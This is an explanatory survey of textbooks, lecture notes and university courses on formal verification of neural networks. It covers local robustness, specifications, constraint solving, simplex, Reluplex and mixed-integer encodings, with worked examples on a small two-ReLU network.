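# Teaching texts on formal verification of neural networks

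## What neural network verification is and which texts teach it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. The set might contain every image that differs slightly from a given photograph, or every combination of speeds and distances at which one aircraft may meet another. Verification is part of formal methods, a branch of computer science that expresses a system and its requirements mathematically and uses an algorithm to check whether the system meets them. Formal methods developed around hand-written software, and researchers have only recently applied them to modern neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021) describes his *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* as the first introduction to the basic ideas. Surveys, lecture notes and university courses now teach them too.

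### What a network computes

In verification, a neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The function repeats two kinds of step many times. An affine step multiplies each incoming number by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant. A non-linear step then applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in these texts is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Activation functions allow a large enough network to approximate any continuous function; without them, all the affine steps would combine into a single affine step. The weights come from training on data, so no programmer chose them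 individually and nobody can explain what each one is for.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The input (0.6, 0.2) gives z1 = 0.8, z2 = 0.4 and y = 1.2. The input (−0.5, 0.2) gives z1 = −0.3 and z2 = −0.7, so both ReLUs return zero and y = 0. Over the whole square of inputs, z1 and z2 can each take any value between −2 and 2. Both neurons are therefore unstable, meaning that each ReLU passes its value on for some points in the square and returns zero for others.

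### Testing and proof

Suppose y must never exceed 2. A tester would run the network on many inputs, but a proof has to cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. Here four cases are enough. If z1 and z2 are both positive, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only z1 is positive, then y = x1 + x2, and if only z2 is positive, then y = x1 − x2. Both are also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0. The requirement therefore holds everywhere in the square. Each further unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, which is why proofs can take so much computation.

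If we lower the limit to 1.99, the requirement is false, because the input (1, 1) gives exactly 2. But the inputs that violate it fill only about 0.25% of the square, so a hundred inputs drawn at random would all pass about 78% of the time.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with two networks, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. The first has simple weights, and a line of algebra shows that it returns the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig lists its outputs at three points: 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). From these results, it also seems to return the larger input, with a small error. But for (−3, −2), where the larger input is −2, it returns 0.07, a failure that the three tests on positive inputs did not reveal.

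Nearly all the proofs in these texts treat the network as a function over the real numbers, but computers round numbers. Albarghouthi warns, citing work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, that a network proved robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust when it runs on a real machine.

### Local robustness and two distances

Nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Bollig adds that anyone who had one would probably no longer need the network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, the most studied of which is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly labelled input c if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of c.

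Two ways of measuring distance dominate the literature. The l-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Between (1, 2) and (2, 4) the l-infinity distance is 2 and the l2 distance is √5, or about 2.24. (Albarghouthi uses this very pair as an example, and his book misprints the l2 distance as √3.)

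The choice of distance matters a good deal for images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces an image at l-infinity distance 0.1 from the original but at l2 distance 2.8. Changing one black pixel to white produces an image at distance 1 by both measures. An l-infinity limit of 1 would allow that change, but it would also allow every other possible image. An l2 limit of 1 allows strong changes in only a few pixels, so l2 suits small marks such as a spot of ink, while l-infinity suits faint changes spread over the whole image.

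The small network can serve as a classifier that labels an input "high" when y is above 1 and "low" otherwise. At (0.7, 0.7) the output is 1.4, so the label is "high". The nearest input labeled "low" is (0.5, 0.5), where y is exactly 1. It lies at l-infinity distance 0.2 and l2 distance 0.28. With ε = 0.25, the network is locally robust at (0.7, 0.7) under the l2 distance but not under the l-infinity distance, so a robustness claim must state which distance it uses.

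The l-infinity distance is also prominent in teaching for a technical reason. The inputs within a given l-infinity distance of c form a box (a square in two dimensions), which a computer can store exactly as one interval per coordinate. The inputs within a given l2 distance form a ball (a disc in two dimensions), which a box can enclose but not represent exactly.

A robust classifier can still be inaccurate. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that a classifier that assigns every input to the same class is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy. A proof of local robustness also covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen input, so it guarantees nothing about a new photograph unless that photograph falls inside a verified neighbourhood.

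### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network satisfies a specification. The specification states precisely which inputs are covered and what must be true of their outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2021) defines the two qualities by which the field judges verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports every property that holds. Neither quality is enough alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. A verifier with both is a full decision procedure, meaning that, given enough time, it determines whether any property it accepts holds.

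All the algorithms in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but many give up completeness for speed by over-approximating the set of possible outputs. The outputs of the small network fill the interval from 0 to 2 exactly, but a fast method might return the interval from 0 to 3, which includes values the network cannot produce. This interval proves that y never exceeds 3. The method cannot rule out that y exceeds 2.5, because the interval includes values above 2.5. It also cannot refute the false claim that y stays below 1.5. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, the property may be either true or false.

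Albarghouthi uses "sound" and "complete" slightly differently, to describe the translation of a network into a logical formula. The translation is sound if the formula misses no behaviour of the network, and complete if the formula adds none. The meanings are related, since missing a behaviour would make a verifier unsound, but students who move between the texts should check what the words describe.

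### The books and lecture notes

Albarghouthi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote his book for senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students who may know neither deep learning nor verification. He credits the students of his course CS 839 as its focus group. The book reads like good lectures, with jokes, short worked examples and very few prerequisites. Part 1 defines networks and the properties we may want them to have. Part 2 explains how to encode a network and a property as logical constraints, and how solvers determine whether those constraints can be satisfied. It ends with Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks in 2017. Part 3 explains how to pass whole sets of inputs through the network, representing them first as intervals, then as zonotopes (sheared boxes that can record how values depend on each other) and then as general polyhedra.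 Its last chapter covers training networks that are easier to verify. Parts 2 and 3 do not depend on each other, so a teacher can drop either.

The author acknowledges most of the book's gaps. He does not cover methods that combine a systematic search with bounds that take little compute, and he refers readers to the papers on Fast-Lin and CROWN, two procedures that compute linear bounds on a network's outputs. Randomized smoothing, which derives a guarantee from a vote over noisy copies of an input, gets one paragraph in the last chapter. The book has no exercise sections. The text is free online, and its early chapters are available in Korean as *신경망검증소개*.

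Albarghouthi refers readers to the survey by Liu and colleagues for a fuller catalogue of algorithms. The survey sorts methods into reachability (computing the set of possible outputs layer by layer), optimisation (treating the network as a constraint and looking for the worst case) and search (looking for an input that breaks the property). Five chapters cover these ideas and their combinations, with a section for each of eighteen algorithms. The survey is a teaching text because Liu and colleagues rewrote existing methods in the programming language Julia, in versions meant for reading. They also compared the methods on common benchmarks. The survey leaves out training, recurrent networks, rounding errors and networks that control a physical system in a feedback loop.

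Singh and colleagues present a later and narrower view in a monograph of about 160 pages. They use abstract interpretation throughout, a theory from the 1970s for analysing programs by computing with simplified sets of values. They go further than Albarghouthi's Part 3 by covering properties that relate several runs of a network, probabilistic guarantees, the reuse of proofs when a network changes slightly, and, in a long chapter, certified training, which builds the verifier's bound into the training objective. They also ask whether a proof of robustness depends on image features that mean anything to a person, a question the older books don't cover. They write for practitioners in the natural sciences, aerospace and finance as well as for computer scientists. A beginner will still find the material easier after reading Albarghouthi.

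Bollig's notes, released in April 2026, come from lectures he gave in 2023/2024 in MPRI, a research master's programme in Paris. He says he is interested in what is possible in principle rather than in optimal algorithms. For example, he proves that an algorithm can decide every statement in linear real arithmetic, a logic that can describe ReLU networks. The proof encodes real numbers as infinite strings of symbols and processes them with Büchi automata, simple machines that read such strings. He then shows that a basic verification question about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in all cases. The last chapter covers attention and transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Neither of the 2021 books has a chapter on these topics.

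### University courses and an online guide

In autumn 2025, ETH Zurich taught verification in four of the thirteen weekly sessions of a course on trustworthy AI. These sessions start with boxes and mixed-integer linear programming (optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). They then cover DeepPoly, a method that keeps one linear lower and one linear upper bound for every neuron, and end with branch and bound, certified training and randomized smoothing. The other sessions cover attacks on language models, privacy, watermarks and evaluation. Recordings from 2020 are still on YouTube, though the teachers warn that the syllabus has changed significantly since then.

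The University of Illinois' *CS 521* (2023) devotes more time to verification, with separate lectures on boxes, zonotopes, DeepPoly, randomized smoothing, complete verification and certified training. Its schedule overlaps heavily with the later monograph from the same university and lists Albarghouthi's book among its resources. Everett's *EECE 7268 / CS 7268* (2025) at Northeastern University has no set textbook. The course alternates between lectures and recent research papers, and it leans towards robotics. After learning CROWN and the duality theory behind it, students apply verification to feedback loops, in which a network's output changes a machine's state and therefore the network's next input.

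*A Guide to Neural Network Verification*, produced outside the universities, is an undated open website that covers foundations, methods and tools, practice, and advanced topics in four phases. It lists the widest range of methods of any of these texts, including several that the courses cover briefly or not at all. Among these are semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, and relaxations that treat several neurons jointly.

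| Author or institution | Year | Intended reader | Methods covered | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albarghouthi | 2021 | Senior undergraduates and new graduate students, no background needed | Logical constraints, Reluplex, intervals, zonotopes, polyhedra, certified training | No exercise sections; worked examples |
| Liu and colleagues | 2021 | Readers who want algorithms side by side | Reachability, optimisation, search and their combinations | No exercise chapters; readable Julia code |
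| Singh and colleagues | 2025 | Computer scientists and practitioners in other fields | Abstract interpretation, relational and probabilistic properties, certified training, interpretation of proofs | No exercise chapters |
| Bollig | 2026 | Master's students of verification | Linear real arithmetic, automata, undecidability, transformers | None in the contents list |
| ETH Zurich | 2025 | Students with linear algebra, analysis, probability and machine learning | Boxes, integer programming, DeepPoly, branch and bound, certified training, randomized smoothing | Weekly sheets with solutions; group coding project |
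| University of Illinois | 2022, 2023 | Students of advanced programming systems | Boxes, zonotopes, DeepPoly, integer programming, certified training, randomized smoothing | Course project |
| Everett | 2025 | Students of any background; machine learning helpful | CROWN, duality, robust training, feedback loops | Three or four coding assignments; final project |

### Program verification and machine learning

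These texts come from two research communities, which helps explain the differences between them. One community proves things about programs. Albarghouthi begins his book with Alan Turing, who described simple machines that learn in 1948 and proved in 1949 that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. This community treats a neural network as another program, and in some respects an easy one to verify, since it has no loops whose length depends on a calculation. The natural order of teaching is therefore to define the program, state what it must do, choose a proof technique, and cover training last, if at all.

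The other community, machine learning researchers who train networks, came to verification after finding that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a good classifier mislabel it. Training on these altered images, called adversarial examples, helped but did not guarantee that a network would withstand new attacks, so researchers turned to proofs. Courses in this tradition follow the same order. ETH Zurich and Northeastern both teach attacks before verification.

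The University of Illinois course has used both orders. In 2022, the second lecture presented robustness as a Hoare triple, the standard format for stating a claim about a program as a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The 2023 schedule put adversarial attacks and adversarial training there instead, with formal specifications in the third week. The preliminary reading still covered logic and mathematical induction, whereas ETH Zurich expects linear algebra and probability.

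The order affects what students think the subject covers. Students who start with attacks meet robustness first and may conclude that verification is about nothing else. Starting with specifications shows them early that verification can also check whether two networks agree, or whether a predicted house price ever falls as the floor area grows. Starting with attacks has the clear advantage that students see at once why anyone would want a proof.

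This division leaves out a third influence, optimisation and control theory. Liu and colleagues published their survey in a series on optimisation, and Everett's interest in feedback loops comes from robotics.

The texts also differ in notation. Albarghouthi draws a network as a graph in which each node performs one small operation, with affine steps and ReLUs in separate nodes. The small network above becomes seven nodes: two inputs, two nodes for z1 and z2, two ReLUs and one output. He admits that this is unusual but chooses it because a verification method then needs only one rule per kind of node and can combine the rules by following the arrows. Bollig writes a layer as a matrix, a vector of constants and an activation function. In his notation, the first layer of the same network is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), zero constants and ReLU, and the second is the single row (1,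 1) with no activation. Matrices are compact and match how graphics processors run networks. Bollig uses them though he comes from logic and automata theory, so notation is an unreliable guide to an author's tradition.

The vocabulary is more confusing than the symbols. "Interval abstraction" in Albarghouthi's book, "box" at ETH Zurich and Illinois, and "interval bound propagation" in the training chapter by Singh and colleagues all refer to the same basic calculation, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. "Certification" usually means verification of robustness. Albarghouthi's book calls certified training "abstract training", and Illinois covers it under "provable defenses".

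## Stating what a network must do

A verifier needs a specification before it can prove anything. Albarghouthi devotes a chapter to specifications before presenting any algorithms, and lets students state properties that are complicated, useless or even ridiculous, because no method has to prove them yet. Bollig starts with seven properties in ordinary mathematical language and asks students whether each is relevant to machine learning. In his solution, he calls computing a maximum and sorting a list untypical, since neither requires learning from data. He then introduces a formal language for writing the properties down, and covers algorithms last.

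### Preconditions and postconditions

Albarghouthi writes every specification in this form:

```
{ precondition }  r ← f(x)  { postcondition }
```

The precondition selects the inputs that the specification covers. The middle part runs the network f on the input x and stores the output as r. The postcondition is what must then be true. The whole line means that for every x that meets the precondition, r meets the postcondition.

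The line has the form of a Hoare triple, a format C. A. R. Hoare published in 1969 together with deduction rules for proving such statements. Albarghouthi omits the rules but notes that many of them appear implicitly later in his book. This format covers only inputs and outputs, so it cannot express a requirement about how the network reaches its answer.

The small network with two ReLUs, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), can serve as a test for verification methods, with this claim:

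```
{ −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 }
y ← f(x1, x2)
{ y ≤ 2.5 }
```

The claim is true, because y never exceeds 2 in the square, but a method that over-approximates the outputs may fail to prove it. Without the precondition, the claim would be false, since the input (2, 0) gives y = 4.

A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition and violates the postcondition. The input (2, 0) is not a counterexample because it lies outside the square. If the limit were 1.5, (1, 1) would be a counterexample because it gives y = 2. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. Many verifiers therefore search for an input in the square with y above 2.5, and they prove the claim if they can show that none exists.

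### Images, a pendulum and an aircraft

Albarghouthi's first full example concerns the brightness of an image c, such as an MNIST digit:

```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }
r1 ← f(x)
r2 ← f(c)
{ class(r1) = class(r2) }
```

Here "class" returns the predicted label, and the precondition limits the l-infinity distance between x and c to 0.1. This specification is stronger than the plain-English version, in which the image becomes slightly brighter or darker. A brightness control changes all the pixels together, whereas the precondition lets each one change separately, so it also allows faint speckles and stripes. A proof would cover brightness changes, but a counterexample might be a speckled image that no brightness control could produce. The postcondition requires x to have the same label as c, but doesn't require that label to be correct.

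A specification can also involve two networks. Suppose an engineer wants to replace an image classifier f with a smaller, faster one, g. The obvious property has the precondition "true", which admits every input, and requires f and g to agree on all of them. Albarghouthi considers this too strong, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and nobody cares how a network labels them. He therefore takes a finite set S of images and requires agreement only near its members:

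```
{ x1 in S,  |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.1,  |x1 − x3| ≤ 0.1 }
r1 ← f(x2)
r2 ← g(x3)
{ class(r1) = class(r2) }
```

Under this version, a network can fail to be equivalent to itself, because f and g receive different variants of the image. For example, the small network can be used as a classifier that outputs "high" when y is above 1. It labels (0.5, 0.5) "low" and (0.6, 0.6) "high", so it is not equivalent to itself when S contains only (0.5, 0.5). The property combines equivalence with robustness. Bollig's version avoids this problem by giving both networks the same input.

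In the pendulum example, which Albarghouthi takes from work by Qin and colleagues, a network must respect a law of physics. The network receives the pendulum's position and angular velocity w and predicts their values a moment later. The pendulum's energy is E = mgh + ½ml²w², where m is its mass, l its length, g the strength of gravity and h its height. (The book calls h the horizontal position, but the formula needs the height.) A swinging pendulum can lose energy but not gain it, so the postcondition is E(h′, w′) ≤ E(h, w), where the primes mark the predicted values.

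With g = 9.8, a pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre, momentarily at rest at a height of 0.1 metres, has an energy of 0.98 joules. If the network predicts a height of 0.05 metres and an angular velocity of 1 radian per second, the predicted energy is 0.49 + 0.5 = 0.99 joules, which is more than the pendulum started with, so this is a counterexample. The property still permits some very bad predictions. A network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point would satisfy it for every real pendulum.

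The aircraft example is the most famous in the field. Katz and colleagues tested their solver Reluplex on it. A collision-avoidance system needs a very large table of rules, and engineers trained a network to stand in for the table because the network takes far less memory. It receives the speeds of the aircraft and of an intruder, two angles that describe their relative directions, the distance between them and the previous action. It then gives a score to each of five actions (left, right, strong left, strong right or nothing), and the system takes the action with the lowest score. One property covers an intruder that is slow and far away:

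```
{ d ≥ 55947,  v_own ≥ 1145,  v_int ≤ 60 }
r ← f(d, v_own, v_int, ...)
{ score of "nothing" in r is below 1500 }
```

The distance d is in feet, so the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away. Albarghouthi explains the property as a requirement not to panic, but the property does not fully guarantee this. If "nothing" scores 1400 and "strong left" scores 1300, the postcondition holds but the aircraft still turns sharply.

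Other properties of the same system do constrain the action itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The engineers who designed the software wrote this property and eight others.

### Bollig's logic

Bollig does not use Hoare's format. He starts from linear real arithmetic, in which a formula may multiply a variable by a fixed number, add such terms and compare the sums. It may then combine the comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". To this he adds one new kind of statement, N(x1, ..., xm) = (y1, ..., yn), which is true when the network N turns the inputs x into the outputs y. In the resulting neural network logic, the claim about the small network reads:

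```
for all x1, x2, y:
  if N(x1, x2) = y and −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
  then y ≤ 2.5
```

All seven of his opening properties fit into this logic. One of them is permutation invariance, which means that the order of the inputs makes no difference. His example is a network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people. The logic can also express statements that Albarghouthi's format cannot, because that format is limited to claims about all inputs. For example, "for every y there is an x with N(x) = y" means that the network can produce every possible output. The small network does not have this property, since its output is never negative.

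The logic's main restriction is that a formula cannot multiply two variables. The pendulum property squares the angular velocity, so the logic cannot express it when N is a ReLU network. Nor can it express robustness under the l2 distance, which also needs squares. Bollig states robustness with the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, which needs only additions and separate cases for positive and negative changes. For example, the Manhattan distance between (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 1 + 2 = 3.

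Bollig's decidability result for linear real arithmetic carries over to statements about ReLU networks. The problem would remain decidable if multiplication were allowed, as Alfred Tarski showed, but Albarghouthi points out that the best known algorithms can take doubly exponential time. He therefore requires preconditions and postconditions to be linear from the material on constraint solving onward. The pendulum example does not meet this requirement.

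The activation functions also affect what the logic can express. If the networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, formulas can define the exponential function and, through logarithms, multiplication. They can then express the pendulum property, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every statement in this larger logic. Albarghouthi says that the exponential, like the cosine, makes the problem undecidable, while Bollig treats the exponential case as open.

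The logic also has no temporal operators. Bollig mentions that a controller may need to guarantee that whenever some quantity reaches a critical level, it soon falls below that level again. His formulas can describe a fixed number of steps by feeding the output of one copy of a network into the next, but they cannot express that something eventually happens.

### Comparing several runs

Some faults can't be detected from a single output. For example, a lender that uses a network to decide loans might want the decisions not to depend on gender. One refusal can't show whether they do, so the specification has to compare two applicants. In Bollig's version, any two permitted inputs that agree on all the non-sensitive features must receive the same decision. A counterexample is a pair of applicants with, say, the same age and salary but different genders, where only one gets the loan.

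This is a narrow definition of fairness. A network that never receives the applicant's gender satisfies it automatically, even if it treats men and women differently by using another feature that correlates with gender. A proof would show that changing the gender entry alone never changes the decision.

Monotonicity also compares two runs. It means that a larger input never produces a smaller output:

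```
{ x > x′ }
r ← f(x)
r′ ← f(x′)
{ r ≥ r′ }
```

Albarghouthi's book misprints the last line as r′ ≥ r′, which is always true, but the explanation around it is correct. His example is a network that estimates the risk of complications in surgery, which should not give a lower estimate for a higher age. If the network has several inputs, the precondition should also keep the other inputs equal, since an older patient may be healthier in other respects. The small network is monotonic in x1, because neither ReLU's output can fall as x1 rises. It is not monotonic in x2, because moving from (0, −1) to (0, 0) increases x2 but lowers y from 1 to 0.

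A verifier can check such a property by treating the two runs as two copies of the network with separate variables, which doubles the number of neurons. Computer scientists usually call claims about several runs hyperproperties, but Singh and colleagues call them relational. Cordeiro and colleagues use "hyper-properties" differently, for guarantees that cover any input, not only inputs close to the data.

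### The difficulty of choosing a property

None of these specifications amounts to correctness. When Turing proved his factorial routine correct, he could compare it with a function mathematicians had already defined. "Dog" has no such mathematical definition, so a sceptic might say that verification has replaced the question people care about with an easier one.

Bollig accepts the premise but replies that many other desirable properties, such as robustness and fairness, have precise definitions. Albarghouthi likewise replies that we can often describe some of the behaviour we want without describing all of it. For example, a factory robot must stay below a certain speed, whatever else it does, and a vision system should not report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A.

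I think this reply works when the property is a real requirement, because any violation is then a real fault. It works less well for robustness, where a distance is used to approximate whether two images look alike. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than 0.1 and still leave it readable, so the usual specification doesn't cover the rotated image. The specification can also require the wrong behaviour, because there must be images between a 1 and a 7 where the label ought to change, and a robustness requirement around one of those images forbids the change. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a recent definition, confidence-based robustness, that allows the label to change close to the boundary between two classes.

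Other kinds of input need other substitutes. For a network that judges whether a film review is positive, Albarghouthi says that replacing a word with a synonym from a thesaurus should not change the answer. He would like a malware detector to flag every program that is equivalent to a known piece of malware and written similarly. But no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so a verifier would need a cruder precondition.

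Albarghouthi agrees with those who find specification harder than verification, and he calls specification one of the field's hardest and least discussed problems. Even the aircraft properties had to be written by experts, who may have missed unusual cases. Those experts were writing about distances and speeds, which have a meaning outside the network, whereas nobody has comparable expertise about individual pixels.

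### Specification languages and Vehicle

Even someone who knows what to require may struggle to write it down for a verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages in which people state properties. Most verifiers read VNN-LIB, a simple format that the field's annual competition also uses. As Cordeiro and colleagues described it in 2025, a VNN-LIB file could refer to only one network, so it could not state that two networks are equivalent. Users had to negate their properties by hand, because the format could express only the existence of an input that meets given conditions. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image, and the format had no formally defined meaning to check those lines against.

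Another difficulty, called the embedding gap, is the mismatch between the quantities people reason about and the numbers a network receives. Suppose a network takes a yes-or-no answer as 0 or 1. A specification that allows only these two values forces the verifier to consider separate cases, and the computing time grows quickly with more such inputs. The usual shortcut is to allow any value from 0 to 1, but then the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

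Vehicle is a programming language for writing specifications in terms closer to how people think about them. A user can define a valid image as one whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1, define a small perturbation, and combine the two to define robustness over a whole dataset. (The brightness property above doesn't check that images are valid, so it also covers pixels darker than black.) Vehicle's types record the size of each input and output, so the compiler can reject a mismatch before verification starts. Users can also describe how real quantities become network inputs, which is meant to close the embedding gap.

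From one specification, Vehicle can produce queries for a verifier, an objective for training the network, and a statement for Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In Agda, the user can prove properties of the larger system that contains the network. Cordeiro and colleagues compare Vehicle with CAISAR, a platform whose specification language can also handle several networks and datasets. Vehicle's types are more expressive, but CAISAR connects to many more verifiers and can make them work together. Developers of both tools helped write the comparison, which does not test whether users make fewer mistakes with either tool. In both languages, the user still has to choose ε.

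## Exact verification by constraint solving

Part 2 of Albarghouthi's book teaches students to check a network against a precise specification using a constraint solver. Students write the network, the precondition and the negation of the postcondition as one set of constraints. The solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints, which form a counterexample, or proves that no such values exist, which means the network meets the specification.

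### From neurons to constraints

Every neuron contributes a constraint that links its input to its output. An affine step becomes an equation. A ReLU with input z and output r becomes a choice: either z is positive and r = z, or z is at most zero and r = 0. For the small network and the claim that y never exceeds 2.5, the constraints are:

```
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
(z1 > 0 and r1 = z1) or (z1 ≤ 0 and r1 = 0)
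(z2 > 0 and r2 = z2) or (z2 ≤ 0 and r2 = 0)
y = r1 + r2
y > 2.5
```

The first line is the precondition and the last is the negated postcondition. Albarghouthi's own encoding is longer because he gives each node separate variables for its inputs and its output, then adds an equation for every arrow in the graph. This makes the translation mechanical, and the formula's length still grows only in proportion to the network's size.

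Activation functions that are not made of straight pieces need an approximation. Albarghouthi encloses the curve of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, his constraints allow any output from 0.5 to 0.73. A solver can still prove properties this way, but a counterexample may rely on an output that the sigmoid never produces for that input.

The boxes also show how easily rounding can make an encoding unsound. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.7311 and the sigmoid of −1 is 0.2689, but the book uses 0.73 and 0.26 as upper limits. The printed constraints therefore exclude a few outputs that the function produces, so a verifier that used them could report a false property as proved. To stay sound, a verifier has to round upper limits up and lower limits down.

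### Dividing the work between logic and arithmetic

Without the two "or" lines, the constraints would be linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Albarghouthi handles the "or" with DPLL modulo theories, the method behind modern SMT solvers, which work on formulas that mix logic with arithmetic or other theories.

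DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, works on formulas whose variables are true or false. Its input is a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or". If a clause has only one member left, DPLL makes that member true and simplifies the other clauses. When no such clause remains, it picks a variable, tries one value, and goes back to try the other if the first fails. One of the book's examples has the clauses (p or r), (not p or q) and (not q or not r). Setting p to true leaves only q in the second clause, so q must be true. Then r must be false, and all three clauses hold.

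Formulas are rarely written as lists of clauses, and converting them by multiplying out can make them exponentially longer. Tseitin's transformation instead introduces a new variable for each part of the formula, much as a compiler stores intermediate results, so the length grows only linearly.

To handle arithmetic, the method replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable. DPLL finds values for these variables that satisfy the logical formula, and a second program, the theory solver, checks whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold at once. If they can't, the method adds a clause that forbids this combination of values, and DPLL looks for another.

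On the small network, the combinations are the same four cases as in the proof by hand, with each ReLU either "on" (its input is positive) or "off". The theory solver rejects them all:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output y | Why y cannot exceed 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | z1 + z2 = 2·x1 | x1 ≤ 1, taken twice, gives y ≤ 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 add up to y ≤ 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 add up to y ≤ 2 |
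| off | off | 0 | y = 0 |

The claim therefore holds. If the limit were 1.5, the solver would return a counterexample from the first case, such as x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 1.6.

When a combination of choices fails, practical SMT solvers usually identify the few choices that caused the conflict and forbid those choices from occurring together, which can rule out many other combinations at once. Albarghouthi mentions this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, but refers readers to a handbook for the details.

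### Simplex

The theory solver for linear arithmetic is the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. It is usually used to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints, but verification needs only some solution, so Albarghouthi teaches a reduced version. This version rewrites every inequality as an equation plus a limit on one variable. All variables start at zero, which satisfies the equations but perhaps not the limits. The algorithm then moves a variable that is outside its limits to the nearest limit by changing another variable it depends on. After each move, it rearranges the equations so that the two variables swap roles, a step called a pivot.

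When both ReLUs are on, simplex reaches a contradiction after one pivot. The constraints are y = 2·x1, y ≥ 2.5 and x1 ≤ 1. (The book's version of simplex does not handle strict inequalities, so "above 2.5" becomes "at least 2.5".) Both variables start at zero, so y is too low. Simplex raises x1 to 1.25, which brings y up to 2.5, and the pivot rewrites the equation as x1 = 0.5·y. Now x1 is too high, but reducing it would require lowering y, which is already at its lower limit. Simplex therefore reports that the constraints have no solution.

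The algorithm always chooses the first suitable variable in a fixed order, which is known as Bland's rule. Without this rule, it could cycle through the same arrangements of equations forever.

Albarghouthi's general formula for the pivot has its signs reversed, so students who implement the pivot should follow the worked example after it instead. The example has a smaller mistake, giving the final value of the variable s3 as 7/3 instead of 22/3.

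### Reluplex

DPLL modulo theories may have to run simplex once for every combination of on and off ReLUs. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to postpone these choices. Reluplex stores each ReLU as a pair of variables, z and r, with the rule r = ReLU(z), and first runs simplex without these rules. If the remaining constraints have no solution, neither does the full problem, and Reluplex stops without trying any combinations. Otherwise it picks a pair that breaks its rule, changes z or r so that the rule holds, and runs simplex again.

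On the small network, simplex might begin with x1 = x2 = 0, r1 = 2.5 and r2 = 0, because nothing yet connects r1 to z1. But z1 is 0, so r1 should also be 0. Setting r1 to 0 makes y too low again, and simplex may raise r1 back to 2.5. This could go on forever, so Reluplex counts how often it has repaired each pair. After a fixed number of repairs, it splits the problem into one version where the ReLU is on and one where it is off, and solves both in the same way. In the worst case, it still has to split on every ReLU.

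Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex as a set of rules that a program may apply in any order. Albarghouthi chooses one order, which makes the algorithm easier to program. He also adds conditions that the original leaves implicit, because without them some repairs would achieve nothing.

### The mixed-integer encoding

The same problem can also be written as a mixed-integer linear program. Albarghouthi mentions this only briefly and prefers SMT solvers because they can combine several theories, which would help in verifying a network together with the code that prepares text for it. Tsao's 2024 lecture at the University of Luxembourg, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, presents the mixed-integer model first, with one binary variable for each ReLU.

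The encoding needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the ReLU's input z. If the neuron is unstable, l is negative and u is positive. With a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, the constraints are:

```
r ≥ 0
r ≥ z
r ≤ u·a
r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
```

When a = 1, the second and fourth lines force r = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. When a = 0, the first and third lines force r = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because the same equation, either r = z or r = 0, holds for every permitted input.

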